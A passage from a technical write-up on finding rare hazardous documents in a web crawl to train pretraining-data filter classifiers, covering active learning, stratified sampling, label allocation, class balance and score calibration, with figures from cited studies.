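Adding some random documents to each batch helps only if positives are fairly common. Suppose a missed cluster contains a quarter of all positives. For the broad target, that is a million documents, and labeling 2,000 random documents would find about five of them. For the narrow target, it is 1,000 documents, and labeling the same number would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding even one.

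Lesci and Vlachos (2024), in *AnchorAL*, try to prevent the problem by changing the part of the pool that the selection rule sees in each round:

1. Train the classifier on all labels so far.
2. Choose ten labelled documents from each class as anchors. The first is random, and each later one is more likely to be chosen the further it lies from the anchors already picked.
3. Find the 50 unlabelled documents closest to each anchor in the embedding space.
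4. If several anchors find the same document, average its similarities to them. Keep the most similar documents, up to a fixed limit, as a small temporary pool.
5. Apply any selection rule to that pool, label 25 documents, and choose new anchors for the next round.

With two classes, the temporary pool holds at most 1,000 documents (20 × 50). An unusual positive, such as the only forum post among 50 papers, is likely to become an anchor because it is far from the others. Its neighbours are then considered for labelling alongside only a few hundred other documents instead of the whole crawl.

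The experiments used four text collections. Each run began with 100 labels, including five positives per rare class, and stopped after 5,000 labels or six hours. Lesci and Vlachos compared AnchorAL with SEALS, the neighbour-based method described earlier, and with drawing 10,000 random documents as the pool in each round. Their measure was the area under the learning curve, which adds up the F1 score for the rare classes over the whole run and can therefore exceed 100. These are the results for a BERT model with entropy as the selection rule:

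| Task (share positive) | Comparison | AnchorAL | SEALS | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, agriculture (0.09%) | same time | 78.1 | 65.6 | 65.0 |
| | same number of labels | 64.9 | 63.7 | 54.3 |
| Amazon, four categories (0.09–0.78%) | same time | 77.9 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| | same number of labels | 65.3 | 67.8 | 65.0 |
| Toxic comments (1%) | same time | 119.0 | 100.6 | 107.4 |
| | same number of labels | 99.0 | 97.6 | 94.6 |
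| Business news (1%) | both | 118.2 | 120.8 | 118.0 |

Most of AnchorAL's lead over SEALS came from speed. On the agriculture task, it spent 4.4 minutes selecting documents, compared with 85 for SEALS, so it had time for about 3,700 labels to SEALS's 3,200. With the same number of labels, each method was slightly ahead on two of the four tasks. This equal-label comparison should matter to a team limited mainly by the judge's time.

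In a separate test on the agriculture task, AnchorAL scored 73.5 with anchors and 33.6 without them. Without anchors, the temporary pool is a random set of about 1,000 documents, which at a prevalence of 0.09% contains 0.9 positives on average. The random subsets in the table did better because they had 10,000 documents, which contain about nine positives. For the narrow target, even 10,000 documents would contain only 0.1 positives on average. Retrieving 5,000 neighbours per anchor instead of 50 lowered the score to 68.3, probably because most of the extra documents were negative.

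AnchorAL also found more positives than the other methods, but this is only indirect evidence that it reaches new clusters. Its anchors are already labeled documents, so it is unlikely to reach a group that resembles none of them. For such groups, the team still needs a person or an agent to search for new seeds.

### Combining several rules

Rahman and colleagues used many classifiers to find a varied set of tweets to label. Their method, called pooling, comes from search-engine research and is unrelated to the pool of unlabelled documents. They trained five kinds of model on five older hate-speech datasets and scored a large random sample of tweets. Every tweet that scored above a threshold under any of the models became a candidate, and the team labelled a random selection of the candidates. They had first tried labelling only the top-ranked tweets, but those were less varied.

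About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, compared with less than 3% of tweets in general. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, the collection had 14.6 without one. The best earlier dataset had 10.4, and datasets built only from keyword matches had none by design. A team looking for hazardous documents doesn't have five older datasets to start from, but it could train separate classifiers on papers, rewrites and crawl pages and take candidates from each. But if all the classifiers were trained on the same judge's labels, they would miss many of the same kinds of documents.

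OpenAI used a mixture of rules for an early version of its moderation system, which flagged sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted text. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe three parallel selections from users' text:

- a random sample
- a random sample of texts scoring above a threshold
- the texts with scores closest to 0.5

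They then weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size. A source with 10,000 candidates would get ten times as many labels as a source with 100, instead of a hundred times as many.

To test the mixture, the team started from 6,000 public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 texts and labelling about 2,000. Roughly 40% of the selected texts were undesirable, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Individual categories were 10 to 22 times more common in the selected texts, and the rarest, hateful text with threats, rose from 0.03% to 0.67%. The classifier improved more in every category than it did when trained on randomly chosen texts.

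Markov and colleagues compared only the whole mixture with random sampling, so it isn't clear which part of the mixture produced the improvement. A 22-fold enrichment would be far too low for the narrow target, since labeling 75,000 documents would yield only about 17 positives. The mixture would have to sample from a pool that keyword and embedding searches had already enriched.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a more recent method from Google that uses a language model to find examples near the boundary and experts to label them. They first had a prompted model label a large set of advertisements as clickbait or harmless. They then clustered each group separately, looked for overlaps between the two sets of clusters, and picked pairs of very similar ads that the model had labelled differently. Experts labelled these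 pairs, and the team used some of the expert labels to retrain the model and the rest to test it.

The researchers measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On two tasks, a model with 3.25 billion parameters scored 0.36 and 0.23 after training on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels, and 0.56 and 0.38 after training on only 250 to 450 expert labels. A model with 1.8 billion parameters gained almost nothing, which is discouraging for filter classifiers because they are usually even smaller.

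The comparison also changed both who labeled the ads and how the ads were chosen. The crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts much less (0.59 and 0.41) than the experts agreed with each other (0.81 and 0.78). Krause and Chang report no test of expert labels on randomly chosen ads, so better labels may explain much of the gain. They acknowledge that their method reliably beat crowdsourced data only when the experts' kappa was above about 0.8. For hazardous documents, this is a good reason to send borderline cases to experts and leave the obvious ones to a language model.

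For the narrow target, a sensible early batch might be mostly the highest-scoring documents, with perhaps a fifth set aside for neighbours of the most unusual positives. The team can add more borderline documents as the classifier improves. No study has tested these proportions on hazardous text.

### Is active learning still worth it when labels are cheap?

Active learning dates from a time when people did all the labelling. If a language model can label a document for a fraction of a cent, a team might do better to label everything it has. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* by looking for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. One language model narrowed 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration, and another, GPT-5.2, labelled all of those. Crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the same comments, including 3,800 for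 training.

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, across four classifiers:

| Training labels | Cost | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,974 from GPT-5.2 | $43 | 0.730–0.735 |
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.725–0.740 |
| 530 from people, chosen by active learning | $44 | 0.703–0.714 |

For the same money, labelling everything with the language model worked better than having people label documents chosen by active learning. Active learning also barely beat random selection. Averaged over the learning curve, its advantage ranged from −0.009 to 0.026.

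The two sources of labels led to different mistakes. One classifier produced 243 false positives and 21 false negatives using the model's labels, and 124 false positives and 87 false negatives using human labels. The first set of errors might well be better for a safety filter. But the test counted the crowd workers' labels as correct, and some of the disagreements were about what the definition covered.

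There is a similar argument in legal review. A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool with a 24-person team using active learning on the same 45,004 documents. The AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64% (Cameron, *Gen AI TAR*). In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the team's reviewers could reject documents the software had selected, while nobody checked the AI tool's selections. If reviewers had the final say in both cases, active learning would find 64% and the AI tool 59.5%. Without human checks on either, active learning would find 97% and the AI tool 88%.

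Cormack and Grossman also trained a classifier on 2,000 of the reviewers' labels, using a version of active learning designed for large collections, and it roughly matched the AI tool. They developed the method they are defending, and all these figures depend on an expert's sample of only 73 relevant documents. Still, their objection to the headline comparison seems right, and a developer with a large crawl needs a small classifier that can match a language model.

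Neither result is much evidence about a raw crawl, because positives were common in both. GPT-5.2 labelled 30% of Hakimi and colleagues' filtered comments positive, and the researchers aimed for 40% positives among the comments they chose for people to label. About 7% of the Redgrave documents were relevant. A random sample of 530 documents would contain, on average, about 160 positives at 30% prevalence, five for the broad target and 0.005 for the narrow one. Those 160 positives would be most of what is needed to train a classifier, so careful selection can add little. Hakimi and colleagues make this point and advise putting more effort into building the pool than into the selection rule.

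They were able to build their pool by having a 70-billion-parameter model read every comment because the median comment had 14 words. A crawl of full web pages is too large for that. At GPT-5.2's price of about $0.0017 per label, judging 400 million documents would cost about $670,000, and the real cost would be higher because web pages are much longer than TikTok comments. At the same price, the 75 million random labels needed to find 750 narrow positives would cost $125,000, compared with $125 for the 75,000 labels needed at an enrichment of 1,000.

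Cheap labels therefore let a team stop being selective earlier. If keyword and embedding searches have produced a subset of 200,000 documents, labelling all of it would cost about $330 at the same price, so the team has little reason to choose which to label first. Active learning is still useful for the hundreds of millions of documents outside that subset, and when experts do the labelling, because their labels remain expensive.

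### Batch size and duplicates

Small batches let the classifier learn from each set of labels before choosing the next. Zaher and colleagues used batches of 10, Lesci and Vlachos 25, and Markov and colleagues about 2,000. One method in Cormack and Grossman's 2026 study retrained the classifier after every label. Large batches waste more labels on similar documents, because the classifier chooses the whole batch before learning from any of its labels.

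Larger batches reduce the computation spent scoring the pool. If each pass of a small text classifier over the crawl takes 2.6% of the computation of O'Brien and colleagues' training run, collecting 75,000 labels in batches of 1,000 would take 75 passes, or nearly two training runs. If the team started with 100 labels and doubled the batch each time, it would need ten passes, or about a quarter of a training run. Most labels would then come from the last two batches, so a team that can score documents with less computation, using a logistic regression on embeddings, should keep its batches smaller.

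Labelling one document per group of near-copies saves labels whatever the batch size, and looser groups save more. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) filtered out unlikely candidates and duplicates, then grouped the remaining ads into clusters. A language model reviewed one ad per cluster, and the rest of the cluster received the same label. This method reduced the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and found twice as many violations as an older system without a language model. Copying labels across such loose clusters is riskier for technical documents, because a cluster about one subject can contain both positives and hard negatives. The judge should therefore label several documents in each cluster.

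Forcing variety within a batch doesn't always improve coverage. Zaher and colleagues took the 50 images with the most uncertain scores and labelled the ten that were furthest apart. With one embedding model, this lowered coverage on the varied photographs from 0.804 to 0.751, but with the other it slightly raised coverage on the everyday objects. Methods that selected images to represent the whole collection, without using the classifier's scores, did worse than random selection.

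### When to stop

With most-likely-positive sampling, the team can track how many positives it finds per 1,000 labels and stop when another positive is no longer worth the cost of finding it. If a label costs one cent and the team would pay $5 for another positive, it should stop when the yield falls below two per 1,000. Cormack and Grossman recommend a similar judgement for legal review, based on the slope of a curve that plots relevant documents found against documents read.

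For the narrow target, even five positives per 1,000 labels is 500 times the rate in the crawl. Yields this small are noisy, so the team should average over several batches. If the true rate is three per 1,000, about 5% of 1,000-document batches will contain no positives. The judge's mistakes can also keep the apparent yield above zero. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 negatives, a batch with no real positives will still appear to contain one on average, so experts should recheck the positives once yields get this low.

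Uncertainty sampling gives no such signal, because the number of positives near the boundary is a poor measure of whether the classifier is good enough. The team needs a separate set of labelled documents and can stop when the classifier's score on it has not improved for several rounds. Krause and Chang planned to stop when their model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other, or when it stopped improving. Every model stopped improving after five or six rounds, before reaching that level of agreement.

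A falling yield can also mean that the team has exhausted only the clusters it knows about. Before ending the search, the team should look for new seeds in topics, formats and languages where it has few positives, and run a few more rounds from any it finds. If the yield jumps, the team had missed a cluster and should keep searching.

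## Dividing the crawl into strata and oversampling the suspect ones

To find missed clusters, a team needs labels from every part of the crawl, including parts where no search has found anything. It can get them through stratified sampling, which means dividing the crawl into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each to label. The team can sample the suspect strata far more heavily than the rest and still estimate how common positives are in the whole crawl, because it knows the rate at which it sampled each stratum.

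### Forming the strata

After the earlier searches, every document has a keyword count, a distance to the nearest seed in the embedding space and a classifier score. The team can divide the crawl by these measures and by website, topic and document type.

The web domain (the site's address) is the easiest of these to obtain, but there are far too many domains to make each one a stratum. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) counted the domains in a 200-billion-token subset of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. A team would have to group them, for instance into domains where it has already found positives and all others.

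Wettig and colleagues built two small classifiers, one that sorts pages into 24 topics and another that sorts them into 24 document types. They wrote the categories by hand, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised the ones it applied unreliably. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart. They then trained the classifiers on a million labels from a small language model, followed by 80,000 from a much larger one.

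Topic and format were nearly independent. Their normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for identical ones, was about 0.10. Clusters of embeddings overlapped much more with topic (0.46) than with format (0.13), and using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this. A team that already has embedding distances will therefore probably gain more by adding format than topic.

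*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, describes a much larger effort in which a model with half a billion parameters labelled 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories, including subject, page type and the reader's assumed education. The labelling took about 90,000 GPU-hours, so a crawl of 400 million documents would take about 1,500 at the same rate. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reuses these categories and adds two more, one of which is how long a document's information stays useful.

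Each document must fall in exactly one stratum so that the team knows its chance of selection. If a document belongs to both a keyword stratum sampled at 1 in 10 and an embedding stratum sampled at 1 in 20, its chance of selection is 14.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), and adding the two strata's totals counts it twice. Essential-Web allows a secondary label in each category, so a team using its labels should form strata from the primary ones only. The simplest way to prevent overlap is to put the strata's rules in order and assign each document to the first stratum whose rule it meets.

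It's easy to create too many strata. Crossing 24 topics, 24 formats, two levels of keyword hits, three bands of embedding distance and four bands of classifier score gives 13,824 cells, so a budget of 20,000 labels allows an average of fewer than two per cell. Essential-Web's primary labels form 14.1 million combinations. The team should merge cells with similar expected rates of positives until perhaps three to twenty strata remain. It should also record each document's stratum when drawing it, because retraining the classifier will change the scores.

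### Inclusion probabilities and weights

A document's inclusion probability is the known chance that the team picked it for labelling. If a stratum has *N*ₕ documents and the team labels *n*ₕ of them at random, each has an inclusion probability of *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ. Its weight is the inverse, *N*ₕ/*n*ₕ, which is the number of documents it represents. To estimate prevalence, the team adds up the weights of the positives in its sample and divides by the size of the crawl:

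estimated prevalence = (1/*N*) × Σ (1/inclusion probability), summed over the sampled positives

Weighting each sampled document by the inverse of its sampling rate gives what statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A positive in a stratum sampled at 1 in 500 has a 1 in 500 chance of entering the sample and adds 500 to the count if it does, so it adds 1 on average. The same holds at any sampling rate, so the average estimate over all possible samples equals the true prevalence however heavily the team oversamples some strata, as long as every document has some chance of selection.

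Documents within a group don't all need the same chance of being sampled. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a random sample of user views every day, favouring widely seen and high-risk content. A language model labels the sample, and weighting keeps the prevalence estimates unbiased.

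Hand-picked documents, such as pages an agent finds by trying queries, have no usable weight because nobody knows how likely each one was to be found. Uncertainty sampling picks only the documents nearest the boundary, so most of the crawl has an inclusion probability of zero, and no weight on the chosen documents can make up for that.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation*, measured how far off estimates from such samples can be. In an image collection where 10% of the images were positive, they used uncertainty sampling to label a fifth of the collection. The resulting estimates of the positive rate ranged from 26.8% to 37.5%, depending on the classifier. A team can still count its hand-picked positives if it puts them in a separate stratum, counts each once because they don't represent any other documents,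 and samples from the remaining documents.

### Dividing 20,000 labels among three strata

The best allocation depends heavily on the purpose, as an invented example for the narrow target shows. Stratum A holds 0.4 million documents that ranked highly in the strict keyword search, the embedding search or the classifier's scores. Stratum B holds another 34 million with at least two hits on a loose keyword list, and stratum C holds everything else. The three strata together contain slightly more than 4,000 positives.

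A team that only wants positives should put all 20,000 labels in A, where 0.5% of documents are positive. It would find about 100.

A team that wants to estimate prevalence should use Neyman allocation, which sets the number of labels for each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its labels. For yes/no labels with a positive rate of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

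| Stratum | Documents | Share positive | Size × standard deviation | Labels | Expected positives found | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 million | 0.5% | 28,200 | 890 (4%) | 4.4 | 449 |
| B | 34 million | 0.005% | 240,400 | 7,581 (38%) | 0.38 | 4,485 |
| C | 365.6 million | 0.0001% | 365,600 | 11,529 (58%) | 0.01 | 31,711 |

Neyman allocation yields only about five positives. It assigns more than half the labels to stratum C because C is so large that a tiny error in its rate changes the total a lot, but the team will almost certainly find no positives there.

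The next table compares four ways to allocate the labels. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of positives and the true number.

| Allocation | Expected positives found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All in A | 100 | no estimate for B or C |
| Equal numbers | 34 | 5,400 |
| Neyman | 5 | 4,500 |
| Proportional to size | 0.2 | 9,000 |

Neyman allocation halves the standard error of a proportional sample; halving it by enlarging the proportional sample would take four times as many labels. But the standard error is still larger than the true total. About two-thirds of Neyman samples would contain no positives from B or C, and their estimates would average about 2,000, half the true total. A single positive from B would add almost 4,500 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, but any one result could be badly wrong. Reducing the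 standard error to a quarter of the true total would take about 390,000 labels.

The judge's mistakes matter most in C for the same reason. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless documents there, the sample from C will contain about 12 false positives, which will add more than 360,000 to the estimate. Experts should therefore recheck every positive from C before the team uses it.

### Allocating labels when the rates are unknown

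Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of each stratum, which the team doesn't know before it has labelled anything. The team can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot sample and allocate the remaining labels accordingly, but this can be much less accurate than labelling equal numbers from each stratum. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) simulated five strata in which between 2% and 35% of outcomes were positive. Allocating from a small pilot gave a mean squared error 4 to 38 times that of the ideal allocation, whereas equal numbers gave about 1.4 to 1.5 times.

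The paper's own method stayed within about 15% of the ideal. Before each new label, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from a range that narrows as labels accumulate, then samples from the stratum where a label would reduce the error most. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so the method keeps sampling from it.

The rarest outcome in that simulation was 20,000 times as common as positives in C. A pilot of 1,000 documents from C would contain no positives 99.9% of the time, and a rule that then treated the rate in C as zero would never sample C again. For the narrow target, the team would do better to assume rates in advance, err on the high side for C and set a minimum number of labels for every stratum. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend minimums. The equal split in the table needs no assumed rates and raises the standard error by only about a fifth, so it is a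 reasonable choice when the team knows little about the true rates.

Classifier scores used in place of a pilot can mislead too. In one case in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), scores very close to 1 implied that the labels would hardly vary, which cut a quota from 25 labels to five. A filter classifier that misses a cluster of hazardous documents and confidently scores it near zero would cause the same mistake where the team most needs labels.

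If labels cost more in some strata than in others, the team should also divide each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per label. For example, if an expert labels A at 100 times the cost of the language model that labels B and C, A should get a tenth of the labels it would otherwise get, relative to B and C.

### Separate budgets for training and measuring

For the narrow target, the training sample and the measuring sample need separate budgets. The training sample should come mostly from A and can include documents from any search, whether or not they have usable sampling weights. The measuring sample must cover the whole crawl and will be almost entirely negatives.

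Bai and colleagues argue for using one sample both for estimation and for training the classifier. They divided their images into strata by classifier score and used Neyman allocation with a minimum for each stratum. In each round they redrew the sample from the whole collection, labeling only the images that didn't already have labels, and trained the classifier on the same labels they used for the estimates. The estimates stayed between 9.7% and 10.4%, with 31% to 84% less variance than simple random sampling.

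This works much better at a prevalence of 10% than at 1 in 100,000, because at 10% a sample designed for measurement still contains plenty of positives. The broad target is closer to the 10% case. Even 20,000 random labels would yield about 200 broad positives, and a team could reasonably use some for training and keep the rest for testing.

*NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, used separate samples for training and testing. It trained classifiers on about 4,000 tweets selected by keyword or classifier score, then tested them on 30,000 random ones. Across the models, average precision was about 74% on held-out tweets from the training sample but only 21% on the random sample. Much of that drop reflects the rarity of hate speech in the random sample, where only 0.16% of tweets were hateful, compared with at least a quarter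 of the selected ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for a filter, which has to work at the real prevalence, but it is uncertain because the random sample contained only 49 hateful tweets.

### When oversampling suspect sites pays

Suppose a group of specialist websites makes up 0.1% of the crawl and holds half of the narrow positives. Its enrichment is 500 (50% / 0.1%), and labeling 20,000 documents there would yield about 100 positives. Topics can also serve as strata. Mathematics makes up slightly less than 0.5% of the documents in Essential-Web, and if a hazardous subject were confined to a topic of that size, the topic's enrichment would be about 200.

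Experts can often suggest a good stratum without a classifier. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) notes that in health-record studies, specialists can usually define a filter that selects a fairly large group of patients in which the condition is more common.

Oversampling suspect sites fails when hazardous text is on ordinary sites. A general blogging or document-sharing platform might hold 5% of the crawl and 10% of the positives. Its enrichment would be only 2, so labeling 20,000 of its pages would yield 0.4 narrow positives on average. Oversampling works even less well if the positives are scattered one by one over thousands of small sites, because a positive on one page is then almost no evidence about the site's other pages.

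To check whether positives cluster by site, the team can take those it found without using site information, such as those from the embedding search, and count how many share a site with another positive, excluding reposts and near-copies. If few do, it should form strata from content instead. Before estimating the rate on a promising site, it should draw a fresh random sample of that site's pages. If 1 of a site's 10 labelled pages was positive, the team may have noticed the site only because of that page, so 10% is almost certainly too high.

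A stratum can also be rich in positives and still miss most of them. Tonneau and colleagues drew part of their training data from tweets containing words from lists of hateful terms and frequently targeted groups, and a third of these tweets were hateful. But in the random sample, 93.8% of the hateful tweets, or about 46 of the 49, contained none of the words. A team that looked only at the keyword stratum would have overrated its list. Attenberg and Provost similarly warn that filters based on phrases can reduce the imbalance by orders of magnitude but bias both the training and test data towards certain kinds of positive.

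It is therefore worth using some of the training budget outside the suspect strata. Tonneau and colleagues' classifiers ranked random tweets better when trained on examples chosen by active learning, most of which contained no listed word, than when trained on the same number of keyword-based examples. For the narrow target, this means using agents, unusual seeds and searches within each format rather than labeling random documents from C.

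### The ratio of positives to negatives

After labelling, the team must choose how many positives and negatives to include in the final training set. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, first published in 2003, Weiss and Provost (2011) trained decision trees on 26 data sets. They kept the size of each training set fixed, varied the share of the rarer class from 2% to 95%, and corrected the trees' probabilities for the altered mix.

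The best ratio depended on the measure of success. For AUC, which measures ranking, an equal mix was among the best choices on 19 of the 26 data sets. For the plain error rate, it was not among the best on any of the 12 most imbalanced data sets. On the data set with the rarest class, which made up 3.9% of the examples, moving from the natural mix to 80% positives raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.954 but also raised the error rate from 2.8% to 12.4%.

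The AUC results are the relevant ones because a filter classifier's main job is to rank documents, and the developer chooses the removal threshold afterwards. They support a roughly equal mix only as a starting point, because the study tested nothing rarer than 3.9% and used decision trees, which are very different from the language models developers now use as filters. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter on a set that was about a third positive.

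When the total is fixed, every extra negative also replaces a positive. But a team with 750 narrow positives can add random negatives with almost no effort. In one comparison on census records, Weiss and Provost got a better AUC from a small training set with 80% positives than from one twice as large with 40%. The two sets had the same number of positives, so six times as many negatives made the ranking worse. A modern text classifier may not behave this way, but a team can easily compare several ratios on a validation set.

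Another option is to keep more negatives and give each positive a larger weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) shows mathematically that weighting doesn't replace a balanced sample. If each positive's weight equals the number of negatives per positive, and losses vary about equally within both classes, then equal numbers from each class give the least noisy estimate of the loss. With fewer positives, a few heavily weighted documents would dominate training.

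### Choosing the negatives

Random negatives show the classifier what the ordinary web looks like. For the narrow target, the team can assume they are negative, as Attenberg and Provost suggested. The training set also needs hard negatives, which the keyword and embedding searches have already supplied. Mendu and colleagues trained on both kinds, sampling pages by source, harm and topic, but most of their classifier's false positives were still pages that reported an incident without endorsing it. A team may therefore need many hard negatives of each common type.

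Some hard negatives should come from the same websites as the positives, or the classifier may learn to recognise the site instead of the hazard. The judge needs to label these pages, because positives are much more common on those sites than on the web at large. At the 0.5% rate in stratum A, 500 pages assumed to be negative would include two or three positives.

With 750 positives, a first attempt might use 1,500 negatives: 500 random pages, 500 hard negatives from the searches and 500 pages from the same sites as the positives. No study has tested this mix for hazardous documents, so the team should vary it and compare the results.

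A limit per website keeps one site from dominating the positives. Suppose 300 of the 750 positives come from one site and the other 450 come from 90 sites with five each. The effective number of sites, which is 1 divided by the sum of the sites' squared shares of the positives, measures variety. Here it is about 6. If the team keeps 25 positives from the large site, 475 remain in total, but the effective number of sites rises to about 78.

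The 275 extra positives are still useful for checking whether the classifier recognises that site's other hazardous pages, and the filter should remove them in any case. The team will have to find the right limit by trial and error, and should apply it to negatives too. On a large hosting platform, where thousands of unrelated people publish under one address, the limit should apply to each author or subsite instead. Otherwise it would discard much of the variety it is meant to protect.

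## How selection biases the classifier, and how to correct it

Every search described so far makes the training set less like the crawl. Keyword lists favour certain words, journal seeds favour academic prose, and active learning favours documents that an earlier classifier scored highly or was unsure about. A filter classifier trained on these documents can do well on held-out documents from the same searches but badly on the crawl. A formula corrects some of this bias, but correcting most of it requires different training documents.

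### Scores that are too high

A classifier trained on an enriched set overstates the chance that a crawled document is positive. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) describes a simple correction that requires no retraining.

Bayes' rule splits the odds that a document is positive into two factors. One is the odds for a typical document, which depend only on prevalence. The other is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the document's features are among positives than among negatives. In the simplest case, enrichment changes only the prevalence factor, so the correction replaces that factor and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. If *r* is the share of positives in the training set and *p* is their share among the documents the classifier will read, then

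corrected odds = odds × (*p*/*r*) / ((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

About 34% of O'Brien and colleagues' training documents were positive. They ran their classifier only on keyword hits, and the judge had labelled about 11% of the hits in the training set positive. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1. Multiplying by (0.11/0.34) / (0.89/0.66) corrects the odds to 0.24, which is a probability of 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19.

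The correction would be much larger if the classifier read the whole crawl. The last column assumes a classifier for the narrow target with the same share of positives in its training set:

| Score | Keyword hits (11% positive) | Whole crawl, broad target | Whole crawl, narrow target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 4.9 million |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1.9% | 1 in 52,000 |
| 0.9 | 68% | 15% | 1 in 5,700 |
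| 0.99 | 96% | 66% | 1 in 520 |

Most of the evidence on inflated scores comes from medicine. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for balancing training data, describes a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which balancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the chance of the rare outcome. Balancing didn't improve the ranking of patients, and moving the threshold without balancing gave the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Another study in the review built 1,566 models from health records and had similar results. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which repeated published clinical prediction tasks, advises against routine balancing when the aim is accurate probabilities.

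These results seem to conflict with Weiss and Provost's finding that a balanced mix often produces the best ranking, but their balanced sets also contained more real positives. A team can't follow the medical advice for the narrow target, because a training set with the natural mix would contain almost no positives. The team has to enrich the training set and correct the scores afterwards.

The correction never changes the ranking of documents, so a team that sets its threshold by the share of documents removed doesn't need it. It matters when someone reads a score as a probability, for instance to estimate how many flagged documents are positive or to pick the documents the classifier is truly uncertain about.

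### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that each class has the same mix of features in the training set as in the crawl. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting antibiotic resistance, similarly assumes that resistant cases have the same mix of features at every hospital and that only their frequency differs. Targeted selection breaks the formula's assumption, because positives found through keywords or journal seeds aren't a random sample of the crawl's positives.

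The correction formula also fails with synthetic positives. SMOTE creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones, and *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the formula on a model trained that way. The gap between predicted and actual probabilities rose from 0.090 to 0.096, although the formula is exact when a team has only discarded negatives at random. Language-model rewrites also change what the positive class looks like, though not by interpolation, and they made up 68% of O'Brien and colleagues' training positives.

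The corrected value of 0.19 is probably too low. The 11% positive rate applies to the crawl documents in the training set as well as to the hits the classifier later scored. Web pages are easy to tell from journal papers, so the classifier may have learned the 11% rate for web pages and a higher rate for rewrites. A score of 0.5 on a web page would then mean a roughly 50% chance that the page is positive. The published counts fit this explanation. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed about the same share of the hits as the judge had labeled positive, and it should have removed more if the scores were badly inflated.

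Estimating the correction from labelled crawl documents is safer. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one fixed number to every document's log-odds, choosing the number so that the average corrected score equals the share of positives in a small labelled sample. The formula above also adds a fixed number (−1.43 in the example), but calculates it from *r* and *p* alone.

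For the broad target, 1,000 random keyword hits would supply about 110 positives, plenty to fit a single shift. The narrow target would need a weighted sample drawn mostly from the suspect strata. Even with enough positives, a single shift can't correct scores that are too high for papers and too low for forum posts. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) tested 24 yes/no tasks and got consistently good probabilities only from a method that shifted and rescaled the scores and used the new prevalence. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not work well at the new prevalence.

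### A threshold of 0.0105

O'Brien and colleagues used a more cautious threshold of 0.0105 on the data for the last stage of training. A document scoring at that threshold has a corrected probability of only 1 in 390 of being hazardous, so removing it makes sense if missing a hazardous document does at least 390 times as much harm as losing a harmless one. That is easy to believe for directly weapons-relevant text and harder to believe for dual-use science in general.

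The 1 in 390 is only a rough estimate, though, because scores so close to zero are seldom accurate probabilities and the last-stage data had a different mix. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged about 22% of the keyword hits in the last-stage data, twice the share in the crawl, so the same score probably meant a higher chance of hazard there.

Longer documents are also more likely to be removed by mistake. The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens at once, so the team split longer documents into chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If 2% of harmless chunks scored above it, a harmless document with ten chunks would have an 18% chance of removal (1 − 0.98^10).

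It would be better to choose the threshold from held-out positives, for example the highest one that still catches 95% of them. Those positives have to come from the crawl and be found by several kinds of search, because a threshold that catches 95% of hazardous journal papers may catch far fewer hazardous forum posts.

### Keywords as shortcuts

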